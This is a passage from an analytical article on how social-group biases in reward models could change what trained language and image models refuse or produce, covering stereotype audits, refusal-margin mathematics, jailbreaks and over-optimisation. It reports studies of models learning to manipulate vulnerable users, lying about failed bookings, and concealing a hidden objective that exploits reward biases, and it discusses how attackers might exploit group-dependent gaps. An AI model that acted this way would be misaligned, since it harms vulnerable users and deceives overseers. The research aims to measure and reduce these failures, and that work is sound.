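| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The large gaps for religion compare only the best-matched and worst-matched groups. With more groups, or with very small ones, chance alone tends to produce a wider gap. This probably explains why English proficiency shows large gaps that are often not significant. The p-values are also probably too small. The significance tests work on pairs of responses, and each participant supplied many pairs, so one person's habits can count many times.

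Each group also asked its own questions, so if members of one religion mostly discussed subjects on which the responses were nearly equal in quality, any reward model would agree with them less often. The evidence is strongest for ethnicity and location, where differences recur across almost all the models. Li and colleagues suggest that the uneven global distribution of paid labellers may be the cause, though they had no data on who labelled the training pairs.

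Participants also said what they wanted from a chatbot, and safety was among the qualities on which groups differed most. Reward models trained on different groups' ratings might therefore score refusals differently. But the agreement rate combines conversations on every subject, so it could be equal for two groups even if the model matches only one group's preferences about when to refuse.

### Stereotypes and misleading totals

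Several audits use StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that each come with a stereotyped continuation, an unstereotyped one and an irrelevant one. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran it on 27 models. Of these, 16 were dedicated reward models and most of the others were policies trained with DPO, which they scored through the implied reward. For each model they calculated

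log-odds = ln(share of pairs where the unstereotyped sentence scores higher / share where the stereotyped sentence does)

Zero means no overall preference, and negative values mean the reward model usually scores the stereotype higher. The table gives the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the most downloaded dedicated reward model in the study.

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | How often the stereotype won |
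|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 51% |

The model favours stereotypes about gender and jobs but disfavours those about race and religion. These tendencies cancel out, so the last row alone suggests that the model has no bias. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven disfavoured it.

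A reward model can avoid stereotypes and still score sentences poorly. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, InternLM2-7B-Reward had the strongest preference for unstereotyped sentences. But when the alternative to a stereotype was an irrelevant sentence, it scored the irrelevant one higher 56% of the time, while the other four models favoured the sentence that made sense in 87% to 95% of pairs. Best-of-n sampling with such a model might return irrelevant answers when a subject touches on a stereotype.

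Small changes in prompt wording can also affect the measured bias. StereoSet gives the reward model only a context and a continuation, with no instruction. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B-Reward went from favouring unstereotyped sentences overall to favouring stereotyped ones, and it strongly preferred stereotypes to irrelevant sentences. An audit that uses only one format may therefore measure the model's response to that format more than its group bias.

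Tests of gender bias can also give different results for the same model. WinoGender consists of sentences about people at work that are identical except for the pronoun. Another of the five models, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1, preferred the female version 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no bias. On StereoSet, however, it favoured gender stereotypes in about two-thirds of pairs, more than any of the other four. These results are compatible because a model can score "he" and "she" equally on average, which is what WinoGender measures, and still prefer stereotypical descriptions of each gender, which is what StereoSet measures.

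### Whether better reward models are fairer

Developers tend to choose reward models by their benchmark scores, which would also help reduce bias if higher-ranking models were less biased. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* that they are. Ghazaryan and Dönmez, who measured something very different, found that this holds for some biases but not others.

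| | Song and colleagues | Ghazaryan and Dönmez |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Eight academic disciplines | Groups defined by gender, profession, race and religion |
| Texts | 2,000 real paper abstracts per discipline, each scored as an answer to a request for an abstract with that title | Pairs of sentences that continue the same text |
| Measure | Difference in average score between groups | How often one sentence in a pair beats the other |
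| Models compared with their benchmark rank | 8 | 24 |
| Result | The two top-ranked models had the smallest relative gaps | Higher-ranked models avoided racial and religious stereotypes more, but not gender or occupational ones |

Song and colleagues treated academic disciplines as occupational groups and assumed that published abstracts in every discipline deserve the same average score. All eight reward models gave significantly different averages to different disciplines. To compare models whose scores are on different scales, they divided the largest gap between two disciplines by the model's overall average. The top-ranked model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had a relative gap of 12%, and the second-ranked model, ArmoRM, had a gap of 10%. The other six had gaps of 40% to 263%, ignoring sign.

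Dividing the gap by the average score is a serious flaw, because reward scores have no natural zero. If a model's averages range from 1 to 2 across disciplines, with an overall average of 1.5, the relative gap is 67%. Adding 10 points to every score would cut it to 9% without changing any preference. One model in the study had a relative gap of −112%, and a negative gap makes no sense as a measure of unfairness.

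The researchers also reported an F-statistic, which compares the variation between disciplines with the variation within them and doesn't change if every score shifts by the same amount. ArmoRM was again the fairest, at 70, but Nemotron was the second worst, at 428. Among the other seven models, the F-statistic closely tracked benchmark rank, with worse-ranked models having higher values (rank correlation 0.93). Including Nemotron lowers the correlation to 0.45. The study therefore contains some evidence that better models are fairer to different disciplines, but its most striking example depends on the faulty measure.

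Even a reliable gap between disciplines would be weak evidence of what a policy learns, because each abstract answers a different prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez avoided this problem by comparing sentences that follow the same text. Across the 24 models with a benchmark score, higher scores correlated with more avoidance of stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). The correlation for gender was −0.37 and was not statistically significant. It mostly reflected the difference between dedicated reward models, which tended to favour gender stereotypes at every rank, and DPO-trained policies, which showed little preference and ranked lower on average. The size of a model's bias on WinoGender was almost uncorrelated with its rank (−0.09).

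The favourable results for race and religion may be due more to the base models than to better reward training. When the researchers compared models only with others from the same base-model family, the relationship disappeared. Christian and colleagues also found that the base model influenced how reward models ranked words, even after they took benchmark rank into account. Developers therefore have little reason to expect fewer stereotypes from a higher-ranked reward model built on the same base.

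How fair a reward model appears depends heavily on the test. ArmoRM, for example, appeared the fairest of the eight models in Song and colleagues' study, and close to neutral on WinoGender. Yet it strongly favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet, and Li and colleagues found an 8.4-point agreement gap between religious groups. None of these tests measures whether ArmoRM protects one group less well than another.

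### The comparison that is missing

To test whether a group bias makes unsafe output easier to obtain, an auditor needs to score a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request, then change only the group and score both again. Three of the audits come close to this, but each lacks something important.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared reward model scores for safe and unsafe responses to 1,183 risky prompts. The five models they studied closely preferred the safe response in 84% to 92% of cases. Four of the models did worst on discrimination, out of five risk categories, and ArmoRM and Eurus-RM-7B preferred the safe response in only 76% of those pairs. This is more worrying than most of the stereotype results because these reward models would sometimes reward a policy for producing discriminatory content. There were only 161 such pairs, so the 76% figure is uncertain by about 7 points either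 way. The results are also broken down by type of risk, not by group, so they don't show whether the models prefer the unsafe response more often when it discriminates against one group rather than another.

Kumar and colleagues varied the group by putting different identity statements before the less harmful and the more harmful response in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. They then counted how often the reward model still ranked the responses correctly. The statements had much less effect on this part than on the whole dataset, where they changed accuracy by around 10%. This is mildly reassuring, but the preferred responses in the harmlessness data are often not refusals, and many are harmful themselves. The statements also described the author of the response, while an attacker can change only the prompt.

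Elle's tests included BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different groups in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell. The reward models scored this answer very differently. One never ranked it first, while another strongly favoured it. All of them did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women. BBQ therefore measures, for each group, whether a reward model favours declining to answer. But a model that declines to guess which of two people committed a crime could still supply dangerous instructions, or the reverse.

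Existing measures could even mislead an auditor about which group is less protected. In an invented example, a reward model scores responses to requests for abuse about two groups. For group A, the refusal scores 2.0 and the abusive answer −1.0. For group B, the refusal scores 1.5 and the abusive answer 1.0. An audit of average scores would report a bias against A, whose responses average 0.5, compared with 1.25 for B. But B has the weaker protection, because its refusal outscores the abusive answer by only 0.5, compared with 3.0 for A. The model therefore predicts that people would prefer the refusal 62% of the time for B and 95% of the time for A.

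## When a reward bias changes what the trained model refuses

A gap in reward scores between groups usually helps an attacker only if training turns it into a difference in the policy's behaviour. The mathematics of preference training shows which gaps can do this. A smaller gap can more than double the rate of harmful answers even though a larger one may have no effect.

### Offsets that cancel

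RLHF maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the best policy for this objective as

P(response) = P₀(response) × e^(reward/β) / Z

P₀ is the starting model's probability for the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z is the sum of P₀ × e^(reward/β) over all possible responses to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

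Suppose a reward model subtracts half a point from the score of every response to prompts that mention a certain group. With β = 1, this multiplies P₀ × e^(reward/β) by 0.61 for every response. Z is the sum of these terms, so it shrinks by the same factor and the probabilities don't change. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy.

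Therefore, no amount of preference data can correct such an offset, because the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labels equally well with or without it.

The offset also cancels in methods that compare responses to a single prompt, such as best-of-n sampling, where the same response still scores highest. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average score from each score, which removes the offset. It then divides by the scores' standard deviation.

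### Where an offset still matters

In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) warn against comparing scores across prompts. Adding a different amount to each prompt's scores can reverse such a comparison without changing any preference the reward model predicts.

An output filter with a fixed threshold depends on this kind of comparison. If the filter blocks responses that score below zero, it would block a harmful answer that scores −0.1 under one group's prompt, but let the same answer through under another group's prompt that adds 0.2 to every score. An attacker would want to write as, or about, the group whose prompts get higher scores. The filter would also block more harmless answers for members of the other group.

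Filtering training data by reward across prompts could affect refusals, though less directly. Keeping only the highest-scoring responses removes examples from a group with a negative offset, and some of these may be refusals to write abuse about that group.

Imperfect baselines are a subtler problem. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to predict the reward for each prompt and uses this prediction as the baseline. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. Suppose the baseline is 1, a refusal scores 2 and a harmful answer scores 0. PPO then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. If an offset lowers both scores by 1.5 and the baseline has not adjusted, both scores are below it, and PPO makes whichever response it samples less likely, even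 if that is the refusal.

Wu and colleagues prove that PPO can make different updates for two reward models that differ only by an offset, but they do not show that it ends up with a different policy. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong baseline adds noise but leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged. This is only approximately true of PPO, because it limits the size of each update. The value network, which estimates the baseline, also takes the prompt as input, so it can eventually learn the offset. It would probably learn most slowly for groups that few training prompts mention.

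### How the refusal margin sets the refusal rate

A bias that changes the gap between a refusal and a harmful answer does not cancel. Dividing the formula for the harmful answer by the formula for the refusal removes Z and leaves

odds of complying = starting odds of complying × e^(−refusal margin/β)

In the simplest case, the policy can give only two answers to a harmful request, a refusal or a harmful answer, and the starting model gives each half the time. The table shows what the ideal policy does when the reward model gives one group a margin of 3 and another a margin of 2.

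| β | Refusal margin | Complies with one request | Complies at least once in ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 1 | 2 | 11.9% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8% | 17% |

With β = 1, lowering the margin by one point makes harmful answers two and a half times as common. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.5), the ratio between the groups is larger but both rates are much lower, because the policy follows the reward more closely and the reward still favours refusing. If the margin were −1, the same weakening of the penalty would raise compliance from 73% to 88%. When β is very small, whether any group's margin falls below zero matters more than whether it is 2 or 3.

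The reward model ranks the refusal first for both groups in the table, so checking only which answer it ranks first would miss the difference between them. Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* that a reward model should get the strength of preferences right as well as their order. One of their fairness measures compares groups by the average probability that the model gives to the response people preferred. Offsets cancel in this measure. If every pair consisted of a refusal and a harmful answer, the average would be 95% and 88% for the two groups in the table. But an average over all topics could be equal for two groups whose refusal margins differ.

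Choi and colleagues also prove that the trained policy's gap between groups can exceed the starting model's gap by at most √(2 × KL), where KL measures how far training has moved the policy. This limit is too loose to be useful here. In the example, moving from 50% compliance to 4.7% gives a KL of about 0.50, so the limit is about 100 percentage points, while the actual gap is 7.

In real training, the outcome depends on the starting model as much as on the margin. If the starting model complied with requests about one group four times as often as it refused them, a refusal margin of 3 would leave compliance at 17% for that group, compared with 4.7% for a group with even starting odds. Two groups with the same refusal margin can therefore end up with unequal protection, and correcting the reward model would not be the obvious remedy.

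There are also many possible harmful answers, each with its own score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the policy's initial drift towards agreeing with the user depends on how agreement and reward vary together in the starting model's responses. To a first approximation, the policy becomes more sycophantic if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the others. The same algebra works for refusals:

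initial change in refusal rate ≈ p(1 − p) × (average reward of refusals − average reward of harmful answers) / β

Here p is the starting refusal rate. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration they examined. This is evidence that a biased reward can change a policy's behaviour, but they studied sycophancy, not refusals or social groups.

As training continues, the average reward margin between refusing and complying becomes a worse predictor of how often the model refuses. Suppose the starting model refuses half the time, gives an ordinary harmful answer 49% of the time and gives an unusual one 1% of the time. The reward model gives refusals a score of 3, ordinary harmful answers 0 and unusual ones 5. The average margin is 2.9, almost the same as before, but with β = 1 the ideal policy complies 16% of the time instead of 4.7%. An auditor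 who compared only average margins would miss a group for which a few harmful answers scored unusually well.

GRPO weakens the link between the size of the margin and the refusal rate. If 12 of 16 sampled responses are identical refusals and the other 4 are identical harmful answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives the refusals an advantage of about +0.58 and the harmful answers about −1.73, whether the margin is 3 or 2. In practice, scores also vary among refusals and among harmful answers, so a narrow margin still gives a weaker signal. If the margin is negative, GRPO pushes the policy towards complying.

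### A swap test that separates the two kinds of bias

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly from Meta, measured both an offset and a bias that does not cancel. The researchers collected 1,737 pairs of ordinary requests that were identical except that one said Black and the other white, or one said female and the other male. In these requests, the race or gender of the person concerned should not affect the answer. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each request, and the researchers scored each response under both versions of the request with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. They analysed only responses with no racial or gendered wording to swap, so the response text was identical under both versions.

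| | White score minus Black score | Male score minus female score |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Responses written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| How often the white or male prompt gave the higher score | 69.0% | 73.8% |

The same response scored about 0.24 higher on average under the white or male prompt. If this gap were the same for every response, GRPO would remove it as a pure offset. But the gap was larger for responses written for the white or male prompt than for those written for the Black or female prompt. Half the difference between these two gaps is about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Demir and colleagues interpret this as a bonus that a response receives under the prompt it was written for.

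The bonus still has an effect because it changes the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt. Switching the prompt moves the bonus from one response to the other, so the gap changes by twice the bonus, or about 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender.

The researchers next trained the language model with GRPO against the same reward model, having first fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people to keep its initial bias low. They compared responses written for two groups by swapping the demographic words and scoring both under the same prompt. Before GRPO, the scores were almost the same. After ordinary GRPO training, responses written for the group in the prompt scored noticeably higher. The language model had learned to answer the two groups differently in ways that increased its reward.

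The trained policy also showed more bias on a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, and language-model judges found more differences in substance, tone and assumed ability. The researchers' training methods for keeping answers consistent slowed the growth of this bias but did not prevent it.

This is the best evidence so far that a group bias in a reward model can pass to a policy trained with it. It is not conclusive, because the researchers did not repeat the training with an unbiased reward model, so reinforcement learning might instead have brought out associations the language model already had. The experiment also covered only one small policy, one racial comparison and one gender comparison.

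None of it concerned refusals. If a shift as large as the one for race reduced a refusal margin of 3, compliance in the two-answer example would rise from 4.7% to 5.6%. For gender, it would rise to 6.2%. Even if refusing and complying were about equally likely at the start, which is the most favourable case for an attacker, a shift of 0.29 would add only about 7 percentage points with β = 1. These average shifts may understate the effect on particular requests. The typical change for a single response, ignoring its direction, was 0.51 for race and 0.44 for gender, though some of that will be offsets that differ between prompts. Demir and colleagues also used β = 0.001, which lets small differences in reward change the policy more.

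### Why the direction of the bias matters

Christian and colleagues found low scores for identity terms. This penalty would usually widen the refusal margin, because it falls mainly on answers that name the group. The trained model would then probably avoid naming the group or refuse needlessly, rather than produce unsafe output.

This is not guaranteed, because refusals sometimes name the group too. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* gives an example of a refusal that mentions Mexican people. If both answers named the group, a penalty on the name would cancel out, and if only the refusal did, the penalty would narrow the refusal's margin over the other answer.

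A more serious possibility is that the reward model treats group names as a sign of harm, as hate-speech classifiers have done, and never properly learns to recognise abuse. In an invented example, a reward model deducts 2 points from any response that names a frequently abused group but only 1 point for abuse itself, and it scores a refusal at zero. The refusal margin is then 3 for abuse about that group and 1 for abuse about a group whose name carries no penalty. With even starting odds and β = 1, the policy would comply with 4.7% of requests for abuse about the first group and 27% of those about the second.

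The same reward model would make the policy refuse more harmless questions about the first group. If a helpful answer would normally score 1.5 points more than a refusal, the penalty on the name would make it score half a point less, and refusals would rise from 18% to 62%. A single error in the reward model could thus cause needless refusals about one group and weak protection for another.

An auditor who tested only the lowest-scoring groups would miss the weakness, because it affects groups whose names the reward model does not penalise. Such a group might rarely appear in harmlessness data, or might appear mostly under terms the reward model does not associate with abuse.

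Some evidence from finished chatbots fits this account. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) includes an example in which a model refused a request for stereotypes about Mexican people but complied with one about French people. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures needless refusals and harmful compliance separately for racial, religious, gender and disability groups, and reports gaps in protection that do not show up in overall toxicity scores. Neither result shows that the reward model is the cause.

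The direction of the effect is harder to predict for bias by speaker group. Demir and colleagues describe a hypothetical reward model that prefers friendly answers to prompts about one group and blunt, itemised answers to prompts about another. If the preference for blunt answers extended to dangerous requests, it could narrow the refusal margin for the second group, but the margin would stay the same if the model favoured blunt refusals just as much.

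### Jailbreaks as errors in the reward

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) attributes jailbreaks to a reward that ranks a harmful answer above a harmless one for the given prompt. In the terms used here, such prompts have a negative refusal margin. If mentioning a group could push the margin below zero, group bias would be one source of jailbreaks.

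Outsiders rarely have the reward model behind a chatbot, so Xie and colleagues calculated an implied reward from the chatbot's own probabilities, much as DPO does:

reward gap = log(P(harmless) / P₀(harmless)) − log(P(harmful) / P₀(harmful))

P is the chatbot's probability for an answer, and P₀ is a reference model's probability for the same answer. The reference is ideally the same model before safety training. A negative gap means that, relative to the reference model, the chatbot favours the harmful answer over the harmless one.

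The researchers first tested this gap on five models that already had a planted trigger for harmful behaviour. The gap was negative for about 20% of prompts without a trigger, about 40% with the other models' triggers, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. They then varied the text added to harmful requests and counted how often several chatbots answered without a standard refusal phrase. For one of them, Vicuna-13B, a negative gap almost always meant a successful jailbreak. The gap also ranked a randomly chosen success ahead of a randomly chosen failure 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the probability of the harmful answer alone.

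These results show that the gap is a good indicator of jailbreaks, but they are weaker evidence about what causes them. The calculation uses the chatbot's own probabilities, so anything that makes the chatbot more willing to give a harmful answer also tends to lower the gap. A chatbot might fail on an unfamiliar prompt even though the reward model used in its training would have scored the refusal higher, and correcting the reward model would not by itself fix that failure.

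A jailbreak also doesn't require a negative gap. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 10.6% of the harmful requests without a refusal phrase within ten attempts, even though the gap was positive on every test prompt. Some of those answers may have been harmless, since the test only looked for refusal phrases. But the two-answer example also suggests that jailbreaks can occur with a positive gap, because a policy with a positive refusal margin still complies some of the time.

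Xie and colleagues did not vary any social group, so their study supports the claim about groups only by analogy. A group's name is one of many features of a prompt that could reduce a refusal's lead over a harmful answer. The measured shifts of 0.18 and 0.29 are too small to explain jailbreaks where the refusal was well ahead, for example by 3 points, but they could make the harmful answer score higher where the lead was already close to zero. Such requests probably exist, since the reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely sometimes ranked the unsafe response first, and many other pairs may be nearly tied. A group's name could reverse the ranking for some of those requests, or add slightly to the effect of another attack.

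## Unsafe outputs produced by optimising a biased reward

A biased reward model can lead to unsafe output even when nobody is trying to elicit it. Training and best-of-n sampling both favour outputs that score well, so if the reward model wrongly gives high scores to unsafe content about one group, they will favour that content too.

In an invented example, an image generator produces an unsafe picture 1% of the time, whichever of two groups the prompt mentions. The reward model scores unsafe pictures of the first group above all safe ones, and unsafe pictures of the second group below all safe ones. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 pictures over-optimises the reward for the first group, raising its unsafe rate to 15%, but cuts the second group's rate to almost zero. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 raises the first group's rate to 63%.

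### Optimising an image against a reward model

Researchers have tested this most directly in image generation. Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used generators that turn a prompt and a block of random noise into a picture in a single step. The same prompt with different noise gives a different picture, so it is possible to improve a picture by changing the noise and leaving the generator alone. Their method, called ReNO, looks for the noise that maximises

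λ × reward(picture, prompt) + K(noise)

K is a regularising term on the noise, and λ weights the reward. At each of 100 steps, ReNO scores the current picture, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the total fastest, and makes that change. The prompt stays the same throughout, so a bonus that depended only on the prompt would cancel out, as it does in text.

The researchers used three generators and five reward models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's choices between pictures. CLIP measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the Aesthetic score rates the picture alone. As a baseline, the researchers also optimised a simple formula that measures fine detail and was not learned from data. The formula rewards detail according to the paper's main text and penalises it according to the appendix, but either way it contains no information about people.

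### Sexualised pictures of women

For the first experiment, the prompts asked for a full-body photo of a man or a woman, often with a race and an everyday activity such as reading or cycling. None asked for sexual content. Magid and colleagues ran a classifier for sexual content on each picture before and after optimisation, and counted any picture it did not rate as neutral. They also measured

skin exposure = area of body skin / area of body skin, face, clothing and hair

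PickScore had the largest effect. On average, it raised the share of flagged pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, and it increased skin exposure 2.3 times as much for women as for men. With one generator, the share of flagged pictures rose by 25 points. The published examples include undressing and nudity, but the flagged pictures also include some that the classifier rated only mildly sexual.

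This is the clearest case of a reward model producing content that many developers would want to block. It is less clear how much of the gap between women and men comes from the reward model. The generators may have learned from sexualised pictures of women, which would make such pictures easier for any optimiser to reach. But the effect varied widely between reward models used with the same generators, so the reward must contribute. PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous users of a web app, whose tastes are a plausible source of the effect, though the researchers did not test this.

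An outsider could exploit this without knowing anything about reward models. A request for a photo of a woman reading would pass a prompt filter, and a service that optimised its images with PickScore would sometimes return a sexualised image. The experiment did not include a prompt filter, and a service that also checked finished images might catch many of the sexualised ones.

### Pictures that change race or gender

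The second experiment used prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. The researchers first searched for noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when the prompt asked only for a doctor. They then optimised that noise for reward and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed. They classified each picture by using CLIP to compare it with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

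The table gives the share of pictures that changed category, averaged over the three generators.

| Optimised for | Black to White | Female to male | Male to female |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1% | 16.2% | 12.6% |
| ImageReward | 80.5% | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| CLIP | 32.8% | 25.8% | 13.4% |
| PickScore | 8.0% | 11.1% | 11.9% |
| Aesthetic | 5.7% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| Baseline | 10.4% | 8.8% | 3.1% |

The paper's introduction reports that optimising images for ImageReward and CLIP turned women into men "more than 39% and 26%" of the time, which slightly overstates the detailed results. About 9% of women also became men when the reward had nothing to do with people, so the increase over this baseline is about 30 percentage points for ImageReward and 17 for CLIP.

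The changes in race depended on whether the reward was maximised or minimised. When Magid and colleagues minimised each reward instead of maximising it, the share of Black people who became White fell to 21% with ImageReward and 24% with HPS. Minimising HPS also turned 16% of White people Black, compared with 0.2% when they maximised it. These results are evidence against another explanation, which is that the starting noise was unusual, since the researchers had to search for it, and any strong optimisation might return the picture to the generator's default of a White person. The baseline only partly rules this out, because adjusting fine detail may change a picture's content less than the other rewards do.

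Using CLIP as the judge is another weakness, because HPS and PickScore are built on CLIP and may share its errors. But ImageReward uses a different architecture, and optimising for it changed almost as many depicted people from Black to White as optimising for HPS did.

Changing someone's race in a picture is harmful in itself, but it does not make the picture unsafe in the sense used here. Optimising for PickScore sexualised women the most, yet it changed fewer Black people to White than the baseline did, so the reward model with the worst safety problem would have passed an audit of racial drift alone.

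### Whether synthetic pictures exaggerate the bias

Magid and colleagues also scored matched sets of pictures showing people of different races and genders. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even when the accompanying text was unflattering, and the researchers suggest this could explain the drift towards White faces. But pictures in a matched set can also differ in details such as lighting or earrings, which might affect the scores.

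*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) examined this problem by lightening or darkening only the skin in a picture. It used 54 synthetic faces and 210 photographs of real faces, each in seven versions. Xu had four reward models pick the best of four versions and measured how far the skin tone of their picks differed from that of random picks. The table gives this difference in degrees on a standard skin-tone scale, where 26 degrees is about one step on dermatologists' six-step scale.

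| Reward model | Synthetic faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 26.1 darker | 0.2 lighter (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | 14.3 darker | 4.3 lighter |
| PickScore | 5.2 darker | 3.2 darker |
| ImageReward | 0.2 darker (not significant) | 1.3 darker (not significant) |

On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics tended to score the unaltered photograph highest. Lightening or darkening the skin lowered the score, and changing the lightness of everything except the skin lowered it by a similar amount. Xu concludes that the reward model mostly penalises departures from the original picture and calls this a fidelity preference. An audit that used only synthetic faces would have concluded that the model strongly favours dark skin.

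The finding applies to only some of the reward models. PickScore showed the same pattern for lightness but gave higher scores to strongly blurred pictures. HPSv2 and ImageReward did not show a reliable preference for fidelity, and these are the two models for which optimisation turned most of the pictured Black people White in the experiment. On real faces, HPSv2's choices shifted towards lighter skin.

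Xu describes the audit as complementary to Magid's and says it neither confirms nor refutes Magid's findings about race, because lightening someone's skin does not change their hair or features. The objection matters most for the matched-picture rankings, where differences in how a generator renders each group could be mistaken for a preference about race. It does not address the results on gender or sexualisation, because Xu did not vary either one.

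Even if HPS scores White faces higher only because generators happen to light them better, optimising for its scores would still turn Black people White, because the images being optimised are synthetic too. This rendering artefact would matter more to someone who wanted to correct the reward model or use it to filter real photographs.

### Training on users' approval

The closest experiment with language models replaced the reward model with feedback from simulated users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model.

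In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. When all users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training, and sometimes advised users on how to act on the temptation.

The researchers then made only 2% of users respond this way. Their background information implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other 98% seemed independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the gullible users and gave the rest appropriate advice.

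A calculation shows why a small minority was enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are gullible give a harmful answer +1 and a responsible one −1, and everyone else does the reverse. Averaged over all users, the responsible answer leads by 1.92 points, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would maximise its reward by always giving it. A model that can tell them apart gets more reward by giving the harmful answer to the gullible users, so the large average margin doesn't protect them.

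Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored about the same on them as the original. Adding safety data, including Anthropic's harmlessness data, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Filtering out conversations that another language model judged harmful often helped. But in a separate setting, where a chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, filtering stopped it from lying about failed bookings, and it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

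Williams and colleagues defined the vulnerable users by temperament, so the experiment does not show that models learn to endanger a social group. But the mechanism would work with any visible trait that predicted which users reward harmful answers, possibly a dialect or a stated age. An attacker could then imitate that trait to get harmful answers, which would be easier than finding a jailbreak if the trait were as simple as sounding dependent on the chatbot. The researchers did not test whether this would work.

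The paper also explains that ordinary preference training is less exposed to this effect because the model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer. It can therefore only exploit errors that raters share. Training with a reward model would reproduce the effect only if the reward model's scores favoured harmful answers when the prompt revealed a certain kind of user.

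The experiment is now two years old, and its users were simulated. At about the same time, Wen and colleagues found that preference training could lead models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions, which makes the general problem more credible. Later work by Shapira's team on sycophancy and by Demir's team on race and gender also suggests that flawed rewards change a policy's behaviour, but neither team measured whether one group got more harmful answers.

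### Acting on known biases

A model might also exploit a reward model's biases because it has read about them. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study in which Marks and colleagues taught a language model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and then trained it to conceal them. They wanted to see whether auditors could discover the hidden objective. They reported that the model acted on these supposed preferences, including some that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

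Unlike in the other experiments, the reward didn't have to shape each behaviour separately. The model had learned to do whatever it believed reward models scored highly, so a new belief could produce a new behaviour. If a published list of real biases ended up in training data, it could give a model such beliefs.

The study offers little evidence about group bias, however. Most of the 52 biases had nothing to do with social groups. One was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and another concerned a feature of the programming language Kotlin. A third, about answers in Hindi, is closer to a group bias, but it concerns the language of an answer and doesn't reward unsafe content. The researchers also created the model's objective deliberately, so the result shows what such a model can do but not how often ordinary training produces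 one.

### From images to text

The basic mechanism also applies to text, because optimisation in both images and text exploits differences in score between possible outputs for the same prompt. Best-of-n sampling is the closest text counterpart to ReNO, since it also leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

The effect sizes don't carry over to language models. ReNO can adjust noise smoothly and calculate which change will raise the score, whereas text consists of separate words, and language models are usually trained by sampling whole responses and reinforcing the better ones. RLHF also uses a drift penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. Magid and colleagues did not train any generator, so the 19-point and 80% figures don't measure what a model would learn permanently from the same rewards.

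The larger difference is that a chatbot can refuse, whereas these image generators could not. Their optimiser could choose only between images, and a more sexualised one might score higher because it looked slightly better. A chatbot's reward model has usually been trained on examples in which refusal was the preferred response, so over-optimisation will produce unsafe text about a group only where the refusal margin is small or negative. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that reward models sometimes prefer the unsafe response, but they did not break down their results by group.

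## Uneven refusals across groups in deployed models

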